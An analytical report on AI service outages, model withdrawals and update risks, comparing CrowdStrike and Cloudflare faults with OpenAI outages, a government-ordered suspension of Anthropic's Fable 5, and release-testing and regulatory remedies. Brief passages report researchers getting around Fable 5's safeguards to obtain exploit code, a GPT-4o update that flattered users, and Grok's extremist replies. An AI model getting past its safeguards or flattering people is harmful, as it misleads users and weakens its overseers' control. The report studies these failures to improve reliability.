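ThousandEyes (2025), Cisco's internet monitoring service, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the many companies affected by the Cloudflare outage. The disruption did not require any change to either company's models. A bad update to one company's model leaves its rivals' models working, but Cloudflare's fault disrupted two rivals on the same afternoon. A customer that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost access to both.

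### Cloudflare and CrowdStrike compared

| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Cloudflare, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Two new detection rules | A database permission, which altered a file that a program generates |
| Reason for fast delivery | New methods of attack | New kinds of bot |
| Mistaken assumption | The sensor would supply 21 values | The query would find only one set of columns |
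| Response to the file | The sensor read past the end of a list | The program detected the excess and crashed |
| Where the program ran | In the kernel of customers' computers | On Cloudflare's own servers |
| First recipients | All customers in one session | The whole network |
| Time until a good file replaced it | 78 minutes | About three hours |
| Time until service was normal | About ten days | Under six hours |

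The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare faults are very similar. In each case, a security company sent out a small data file through a fast channel without first testing it on part of its network, and a long-standing assumption in the program that read the file turned out to be wrong. Cloudflare has since said it will check the files it generates as strictly as files from users.

Cloudflare's program checked the length of the list, a safeguard that CrowdStrike's sensor lacked. The check kept the program from reading the wrong memory, but to prevent the outage, the program also needed a sensible response when the list failed the check, such as continuing to use the previous file.

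Cloudflare took more than twice as long as CrowdStrike to withdraw its file, but its service recovered far sooner because it owned all the crashed machines and could send them the old file and restart them remotely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also control the servers that run their models, which is probably the strongest reason to expect AI outages to be shorter than the one in July 2024.

### OpenAI's outages

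On 11 December 2024 all of OpenAI's services failed or slowed down badly for 4 hours and 22 minutes. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) attributes this to a new program the company had installed to collect measurements from its servers and so improve reliability.

OpenAI uses software called Kubernetes to manage hundreds of clusters, or groups of servers, some with thousands of machines. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers it. The new program made every machine send requests to the control plane, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. OpenAI had tried the program on a test cluster the day before and found no problems, but the program overwhelmed the control plane in most of OpenAI's large clusters. If the number of requests and the work per request both grow in proportion to the number of machines, the total load grows with the square of that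 number. A cluster 20 times as large as the test cluster would then have had 400 times the load.

The models did not depend directly on the control plane, but the programs around them looked up each other's addresses in a directory that did. Each machine kept copies of recent addresses, which expired over about 20 minutes, so services kept working for a while after the control plane failed. OpenAI installed the program on all its clusters between 2:51 and 3:20 p.m. Pacific time, and customers began to notice problems at 3:16.

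By then the engineers knew the cause. They had received the first alert at 3:13 and identified the new program within three minutes. But they needed the control plane to remove the program, and the control plane was too overloaded to respond. They shrank clusters, blocked some requests and added capacity until they regained enough control to delete the program. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38.

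CrowdStrike's customers had been in a similar position, because their computers crashed before they could download the corrected file. With a silent fault such as Anthropic's 2025 routing error, noticing and diagnosing the problem takes most of the time. Here, diagnosis took three minutes and repair took more than four hours.

The blog post *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (Surfing Complexity, 2024) points out that even a canary release with real traffic can't reveal problems that occur only under full load, but this fault depended on the size of a single cluster. If OpenAI had installed the program on one large cluster and waited half an hour, it would probably have found the fault before installing the program on the others. OpenAI has since promised to release such changes in stages and to monitor the control planes as well as the services.

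Another large outage began at 11:36 p.m. Pacific time on 9 June 2025 and lasted until 3 p.m. the next day. In this case, OpenAI was the one receiving an automatic update. The servers that hold its GPUs, the chips that run its models, updated their operating system every day. According to OpenAI, that night's update unexpectedly restarted the software that manages network connections, which conflicted with another of the company's programs and deleted the servers' network routes. The servers were still running, but nothing could reach them over the network.

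Many GPU servers stayed connected, so the outage was partial. At the peak, between 2 and 8 a.m., about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests failed. OpenAI had no emergency tool to restore the connections quickly, so it reinstalled the system on the affected servers, and from 6:49 a.m. it automated the process for the rest. Afterwards it turned off the automatic daily updates.

OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) describes a shorter failure two weeks later, on 24 June, when a mistaken network rule sent requests to the wrong service. Most requests to the chat completions address, one of the main entry points to the API, failed for 13 minutes until OpenAI removed the rule.

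These faults were all in the infrastructure around the models, so customers could not have avoided them by pinning a snapshot. An outage like the one in December 2024 affects everyone who depends on the provider, whereas a faulty model update reaches only the applications that use that model. In Wang and colleagues' survey, the share of large companies that used any OpenAI model was more than twice the estimated share that used its two newest ones.

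When an AI service goes down, its customers' products lose features. Pingoru's *OpenAI Service Disruption Notice* (2025) reproduces a notice that Prepr, which makes software for managing website content, posted during the June outage. The notice covered only the AI features of Prepr's product. Prepr closed it after 19 hours and 51 minutes, more than ten hours after OpenAI had recovered. Customers may have waited longer than necessary, or Prepr may have been slow to update its page.

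An outage is easier to manage than a silent fault because everybody knows about it. If the insurer's claims tool loses its model for an afternoon, letters pile up and clerks have to read them, but the outage doesn't produce wrong summaries. Agents are a partial exception, because an outage can interrupt them halfway through a task. If an agent pays an invoice and loses its model before recording the payment, the harness may restart the task when the service returns and pay twice, unless the payment system rejects duplicates.

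Business interruption insurance would rarely have covered these losses, because the December 2024 outage and Cloudflare's were both shorter than the usual waiting period. The June 2025 outage lasted over 15 hours, but most requests succeeded even at its worst, so a customer might have struggled to prove that its business had stopped.

### A model withdrawn by government order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave a small group of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

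*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute. The script got its last answer just before 9:58 p.m. and an error a minute later, so Anthropic shut off his access about four and a half hours after receiving the order.

The error was a 404 that told developers to use Opus 4.8 instead. Applications that named Fable 5 stopped working unless their owners had already programmed an alternative. Anthropic's other models still worked, so manually changing the model's name could be enough to get an application running again. Vercel, whose AI Gateway passes developers' requests to many companies' models, also suspended Fable 5 for all its users. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* quotes Vercel's notice,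 which said the company didn't know "if or when" access would return.

The suspension probably did little damage to businesses, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and early users could return to the model they had used the week before. It might have been much more disruptive a few months later. In Wang and colleagues' survey, most of Anthropic's corporate customers already had one of its two newest models in production, although both were less than four months old.

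The government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify security holes in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could find the same holes. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so it's hard to judge how serious the bypass was.

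On 26 June, Anthropic regained permission to supply Mythos 5 to some American organisations. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the suspension, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) also reports. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July. It promised to restore access as quickly as possible for customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but initially gave no date.

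Fable 5 came back with a stricter safety filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When the filter blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. So a developer who returned in July might get answers from Opus 4.8 to requests that Fable 5 had handled in June.

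The suspension lasted longer than CrowdStrike's recovery, though it affected far fewer people and left their computers working. Anthropic's engineers couldn't have prevented a government order of this kind by testing, or ended it by restoring an earlier version. The length of the suspension depended on negotiations between the company and the government.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. It suggests that AI developers and their customers consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If providers can check nationality, they could obey a similar order without cutting off American users. A European bank could then lose a model in one evening while its American competitors kept it. Such an order might also last longer,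 because fewer American companies would be pressing the government to lift it.

### The GPT-5 launch

Companies also remove models for their own reasons. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after many users complained.

Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running software, claimed that the launch had also broken other companies' products. Its post *The GPT-5 Launch Broke the AI Internet* (2025), published six days after the launch, says that OpenAI "killed off a bunch of older APIs without much warning" and that many applications failed overnight. The post doesn't name any model or application that stopped working.

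Later records contradict the claim for the best-known models. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), which compiles dates from the providers' pages, lists o3 and snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as still available through the API in November 2026, 15 months after the launch. OpenAI did not shut down o4-mini, another model of that generation, until October 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Some lesser-known model or interface might have closed around the time of the launch, but Docker was most likely describing the change to ChatGPT as though it also applied to the API.

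A person who liked GPT-4o's manner had to get used to GPT-5 that day or wait for OpenAI to reverse the decision, while a company whose software called GPT-4o through the API was not affected. Docker's advice, which includes keeping a tested alternative from a second provider, is reasonable even though its example is weak. The post also recommends running some models locally in containers, which is Docker's business.

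OpenAI's planned API removals can still stop many applications on one day. It scheduled GPT-5, o3 and four related models to stop on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin says that requests to these models will fail rather than be redirected to a successor, and that fine-tuned models, which are versions that customers have trained further, will stop on the same day. Owners of fine-tuned models have the most to do, because they can't just switch to another model's name and will probably have to repeat the training on a newer model.

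### Cursor's threatened loss of OpenAI's models

Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's xAI, bought it for $60 billion in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, the latest date its contract allowed. It would not provide any new models in the meantime.

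OpenAI said it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts with it before. It also said the contract gave it only a limited period to cancel after a change of owner. SpaceX is also a rival of OpenAI, since it sells its own AI models.

The developers who used Cursor had no part in this dispute. They could have connected their own OpenAI accounts, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists autocomplete, background agents, scheduled automations and the command-line version among the features this would not have restored. A developer who asked GPT questions in a chat window would hardly have noticed the change, while a company that ran agents overnight would have had to move them to another model.

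Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models*, 2026), though he had an interest in making the loss of access sound small. If the figure is right, the other 95% would have continued as before because Cursor used several suppliers, while a product that used only OpenAI's models would have stopped completely.

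OpenAI did not cut Cursor off. On 12 November, the deadline, it extended access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's French-language report *OpenAI fait volte-face* (2026) ("OpenAI makes a U-turn"). SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. Two days later the companies announced an agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in it and adds the GPT-6 family. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their output, but the companies haven't disclosed the financial terms.

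Cursor's customers had 76 days' warning, compared with a few hours for Fable 5's users, but the warning was wrong. Teams that ignored the deadline kept their access, so those that moved their agents to other models during the autumn had not needed to. Neither group could have known this before the day of the deadline.

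## Would CrowdStrike's remedies work for AI updates?

Customers could do very little to prevent the July 2024 crash, so most of the remedies had to come from CrowdStrike. In its root-cause report that August, CrowdStrike described five main changes. Its build tools now compare the number of inputs a feature declares with the number its code supplies. The sensor checks the length of its list of inputs before reading from it. CrowdStrike tests every new detection rule, whereas before the outage only the first rule of each type had to pass a stress test. New rules go to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, or rings. After each step, the company waits and checks for crashes, surges of false alarms and slow machines. Customers can also choose where and when new content arrives.

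CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports further changes. Customers can now lock machines to one version of the content, or set different update schedules for test systems, workstations and critical servers. The sensor can also detect repeated crashes and automatically put a machine into safe mode. This is CrowdStrike's own account, though the company says outside experts regularly review its code and procedures.

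| CrowdStrike's remedy | Date | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing declared and supplied inputs | In use from 27 July 2024 | Automatic checks on prompts, settings and serving code |
| Checking the list while the sensor runs | Written by 25 July 2024, due on affected sensors by 9 August | Checking a model's output before anyone acts on it |
| Testing every rule | By 6 August 2024 | Evaluating every prompt change on every model |
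| Rings and waiting periods | By 6 August 2024 | Gradual rollouts and early testing by volunteers |
| Customer control | By 6 August 2024, with version locking by July 2025 | Pinned snapshots with notice |
| Recovery from repeated crashes | By July 2025 | A tested fallback model |

### Checks before release

A program could have found CrowdStrike's mistake by counting inputs, because the update expected 21 and the sensor supplied only 20. Some AI mistakes are almost as simple. In July 2025, xAI's code added retired instructions to Grok's prompt. A program that compared the prompt Grok was about to receive with the one xAI had approved would have found the extra lines.

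Anthropic's length limit of April 2026 was a similar case. Anthropic wrote it for Opus 4.7, but it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since added a rule to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for its coding agent, that changes written for one model should apply only to that model. The rule is weaker than a build tool that rejects the mistake, because an agent or an engineer can overlook it.

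No such check works for retrained weights, because nothing defines the correct answer to every question. People have to judge the new model's behaviour and be willing to stop the release. Before the flattery incident, OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but used those results more to track progress than to decide launches. In May 2025 it promised that problems with deception, reliability or personality could also block a launch, even if users in a trial liked the model.

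This remedy addresses the actual mistake, since OpenAI's expert testers had felt uneasy about the new GPT-4o and the company released it anyway. It is also practical. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, few enough for experts to spend days on each one. CrowdStrike releases content updates too often for that and has to rely mainly on automatic tests. Some good AI updates will be delayed, though, while testers argue about a vague impression.

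### Testing every prompt change

Anthropic promised in April 2026 to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised to continue ablations, in which engineers remove one line of the prompt at a time and measure the effect.

Broad tests matter because narrow ones missed faults at both companies. Anthropic tested the length limit for weeks and found no problem, then found a 3% drop when it ran more kinds of test. CrowdStrike's automated tests of the named-pipe feature used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the field that later caused the crash.

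Thorough ablation takes many runs. Suppose a prompt has 60 lines and is used with three models. On each model, engineers have to test the full prompt and 60 versions that each lack one line. If each version needs 1,130 tasks, which was enough to detect a three-point fall in an earlier example, the total is about 207,000 runs. With a 5% false-alarm rate, about three harmless lines per model will also appear to matter.

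Removing lines one at a time can also miss harmful combinations. Anthropic says the length limit hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes. A sixty-line prompt has 1,770 pairs of lines, so nobody will test them all. The promise is still worthwhile, because a large provider can spread the cost of testing over all its users. But the tests would cover only Claude Code's prompt, so they would not have caught the 2025 routing bug or a badly retrained model.

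### Rings and waiting periods

CrowdStrike's staged rollout rings should work well for a fault like that of July 2024, because the first machines would crash and the release would stop. Behavioural faults are less obvious, and Anthropic's canary groups missed all three of its serving bugs in 2025. For changes that might make its models less capable, Anthropic has now promised soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before wider release.

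The necessary wait can be long. Suppose a coding tool handles 100,000 sessions a day, the new version gets 1% of them, and users rate one session in 20. The provider then gets 50 ratings of the new version a day. To detect a fall in the success rate from 60% to 57%, it needs about 2,100 of these ratings, even if it compares them with a very large group on the old version. Collecting them takes six weeks, or about four days if the new version gets 10% of sessions.

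In both cases, about 42,000 sessions run on the worse version before the provider has enough ratings, so a smaller ring doesn't protect more people during this period. It mainly helps afterwards. If the engineers leave the new version running for another week while they find the cause, 7,000 more sessions are affected with a 1% ring, and 700,000 with a full release. This benefit could be large, since Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning.

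Anthropic's promise to soak risky changes depends on engineers recognising them. In August 2025, Anthropic changed how it spread work among servers. The change looked routine, so it might have skipped the soak period even under the new policy. CrowdStrike avoids this judgement by releasing every new detection rule in stages.

OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Volunteers who know a model is new can describe what feels wrong, which a thumbs-up button can't record. But they are probably more enthusiastic than the average user, and OpenAI promised this phase only "in some cases", so it can release an update without the phase and not break its promise.

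A provider can also run a new version in the background on real requests and compare its answers with the current version's, without showing the new answers to users. This protects users from the new version's mistakes, but it takes roughly twice the computing power and can miss mistakes that only become apparent when people use the answers.

### Speed against caution

CrowdStrike used to send content updates to all customers at once because attackers change their methods quickly. According to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*, CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers told Congress that the company now treats these updates as code, testing them and releasing them gradually. The last customers to receive an update therefore go longer without its new detections.

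Staging an update is worthwhile if it prevents more losses than the delay allows. CrowdStrike releases about 4,000 content updates a year. If one update a year caused a loss of $5.4 billion, Parametrix's estimate for the Fortune 500 in July 2024, the expected loss would be roughly $1.35 million per update. Staging that prevented this loss would be worthwhile if the attacks let through by the delay cost less than that per update on average. If such a disaster happened only once in five years, the threshold would fall to about $270,000. A single serious attack on a large company can cost more than either figure, so the answer depends on how often an update would have stopped one during the hours of delay.

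AI companies face this choice less often, since a new model seldom has to reach everyone the same day. Fixes for dangerous behaviour are the exception. If OpenAI had held back its Sunday-night edit to GPT-4o's system prompt for a trial period, the model's flattery would have continued undiminished until the rollback reached users.

A fast channel for emergencies is therefore necessary, but it can easily become the normal one. CrowdStrike's content channel existed for urgent threats but carried a dozen routine files a day. One sensible limit would be to use the fast channel only to restore a tested version, turn off a feature or reduce an agent's permissions, and to send everything else through the rings. A new instruction written in a hurry, like OpenAI's, would fall outside this limit, so sending it through the fast channel would require senior approval and testing afterwards.

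Regulators may push for faster patching, which would leave less time for waiting periods. Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Bank of France, has suggested that regulators could eventually set deadlines for installing security patches, because AI helps people find weaknesses faster, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*.

### What customers can do themselves

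In July 2024, customers who called an AI model by a dated snapshot had more control over the model than CrowdStrike's customers had over content updates. That has since partly reversed, because CrowdStrike's customers can now pin content, which changes several times a day, while an AI provider can still change the serving software and filters used with a snapshot.

A machine pinned to old content can't recognise the newest attacks, and an application pinned to an old model misses later improvements until the provider retires the old one. As a compromise modelled on CrowdStrike's separate schedules, the insurer could point a test copy of its claims tool at the provider's alias and keep the clerks' version on a snapshot. It would then see each new model's mistakes before the clerks had to use that model.

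**Checking outputs** is the counterpart of CrowdStrike's check inside the sensor. A simple program can confirm that a summary includes a date, or that a payment goes to an account already on file, but it can't judge whether a summary is fair. A second AI model can try to, but it will raise many false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 summaries are bad, and the checker flags 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. It flags 575 summaries, of which 80 are bad. Clerks then have 575 summaries to read instead of 10,000, but 20 bad ones get through.

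An insurer can also detect an update from the number of flags. If a new model doubles the share of bad summaries, the checker flags about 650. Chance usually moves the count by about 23, so an insurer that knew its normal rate could notice the rise. This works only if the checker stays the same. If the insurer uses the provider's model both to write and to check summaries, one update can change both steps. The insurer also has to decide what happens after a flag, because detecting a problem doesn't always prevent a failure, as when Cloudflare's program detected its oversized file and crashed anyway.

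**Tighter permissions** limit the damage from any fault, even one that nobody notices. CrowdStrike has made less progress here. It says kernel access remains critical for security, and that it will adopt Microsoft's alternatives outside the kernel if they don't make its protection less effective. Most companies that use AI agents have an easier choice, because an agent that drafts refunds can do much of its work without permission to send them. Employees do have to spend time on approvals, and that time grows with the number of steps they have to approve.

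A **fallback model** works best when the main model stops completely, because the harness can switch as soon as it gets an error. Form3, a payments company, similarly runs its services on several cloud providers at once to keep payments moving if one has a problem, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. But two AI models answer the same prompt differently, whereas a payment instruction means the same thing on any cloud. Even Anthropic, which made both Claude Code and Opus 4.7, began adjusting the tool for the model a few weeks before the model's release. An insurer with a small technical team would probably need separate prompts and tests for the second model, and would have to repeat the tests whenever either provider changed something.

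The insurer can keep the fallback model ready by sending it a small share of real work every day. If the insurer receives 500 letters a day and sends 2% of them to the fallback, clerks will see ten of its summaries daily and can report when they get worse. This won't help much with silent faults in the main model, because somebody still has to notice them and decide to switch.

### Have the providers kept their promises?

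Outsiders can check the promises about communication more easily than those about internal testing. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to announce changes to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations. It did so in October 2026 by publishing the lower health scores of the new GPT-6 Luna. The lower scores did not block the launch, but OpenAI had promised only to consider such problems, not to block every update that had one.

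xAI's record is worse. It did publish Grok's prompts, as it had promised in May 2025. But the round-the-clock monitoring it promised at the same time either did not exist yet or did not work in July, when Grok's extremist replies went unnoticed overnight.

The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. InfoQ treats as confirmed a single Reddit user's claim that the wording about brevity stayed in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic said it had removed it, but the phrases he quotes differ from the line Anthropic removed. Another release that month, version 2.1.120, crashed when users resumed old sessions. Anthropic's promises were mainly about the quality of answers, so the crash doesn't break them, though staff should find this kind of fault if they use the same version as the public.

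A clearer conflict came in June 2026. Anthropic had written in its April report, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Less than two months later, it launched Fable 5 with hidden restrictions on requests about building advanced AI. A customer who received a deliberately limited answer without notice would probably consider the model degraded, though Anthropic could argue that restricting some requests doesn't degrade it.

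None of these companies has let an outside body verify its release process in the way a regulator could require. After the outage, CrowdStrike did hire two outside security companies to review its code and process. In September 2025, it announced that it had filled its promised post of chief resilience officer (CrowdStrike, 2025).

### Approved change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a system for approving software changes in advance. A company that wants to sell an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without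 a new submission for each one.

For example, the maker of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it twice a year. The plan would name the test scans and the minimum accuracy a new version must reach before release. The law firm Ballard Spahr's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), covers further details of a plan, such as how often changes happen, whether they are automatic, and whether every device gets the same changes. Customers would also want to know these details about a pushed update.

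The system suits narrow devices better than chatbots. A stroke detector has one job, so its maker can list most of the ways it could get worse. A plan for GPT-4o written in early 2025 would probably have left out checks for flattery, as OpenAI's own tests did, so the April update might have met every standard in it.

The plan also assumes that the device's maker controls the changes. If a hospital product summarises patients' records with a hosted model, the model's provider can revise its serving software, and the product's maker can't describe that revision in advance. The FDA began to consider this in August 2026, when it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that makers may have to monitor the underlying model as well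 as their own. The discussion paper is not guidance or policy, and the FDA took comments on it until 19 October.

The same paper raises the idea of a "competency assessment" modeled on physician training. A product would take standard tests and then be assessed in clinical use. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) lists possible forms of the clinical stage, including running the product without letting its output affect care. If the FDA required a new assessment after each significant change of model, product makers would have a strong reason to choose providers that offer long-lived snapshots.

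### Critical suppliers to banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which began to apply in January 2025, lets financial regulators designate technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) explains that the criteria include the effect of a large failure on the financial system, the importance of the firms that rely on the supplier, and how concentrated that reliance is.

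In November 2025 the regulators designated 19 companies. The *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. On 2 December 2026, Reuters reported that the list still had no company that specialises in AI. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, expected AI companies to meet the criteria in future but gave no date. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI company to be on the list "sooner rather than later".

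Britain has a similar system for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury named Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as the first four, effective from 13 July 2026 (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). They must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents (Verdict, *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*, 2026). Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reported five more in November, bringing the total to nine, none of which is a specialist AI company.

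In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers before the end of the year, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) reports that after the July announcement, the committee welcomed the cloud designations but said the government might need to designate specific AI firms later.

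By late 2026 neither system had designated a company for supplying AI models, although both had designated companies that sell them. Google develops Gemini, and banks can buy several companies' models through Amazon and Microsoft. British oversight covers only services critical to finance, and the July announcement named the companies but not those services. A bank therefore can't assume that the regulators examine how Google updates Gemini.

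EU regulators rely on banks to put pressure on AI providers. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) describes a 31 July statement on how financial firms should manage the risks of advanced AI models. The statement placed no new legal duties on the providers, but DORA already requires banks' contracts with technology suppliers to include terms such as notice of incidents, audit rights and a way to leave. A large bank may be able to negotiate a clause about model changes, while a small one will usually have to accept the provider's standard terms.

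These rules mainly concern services that stop, and designation doesn't prevent outages. Google Cloud had one in October 2026 that affected several European financial firms for hours, and Microsoft had one in November that lasted 24 hours. Both had been on the EU's list for about a year. If a bank's AI model keeps answering but starts to misjudge loan applications, the provider may have no outage to report. Regulators would need to require providers to report significant changes in behaviour, and to define "significant" in a way providers could measure.
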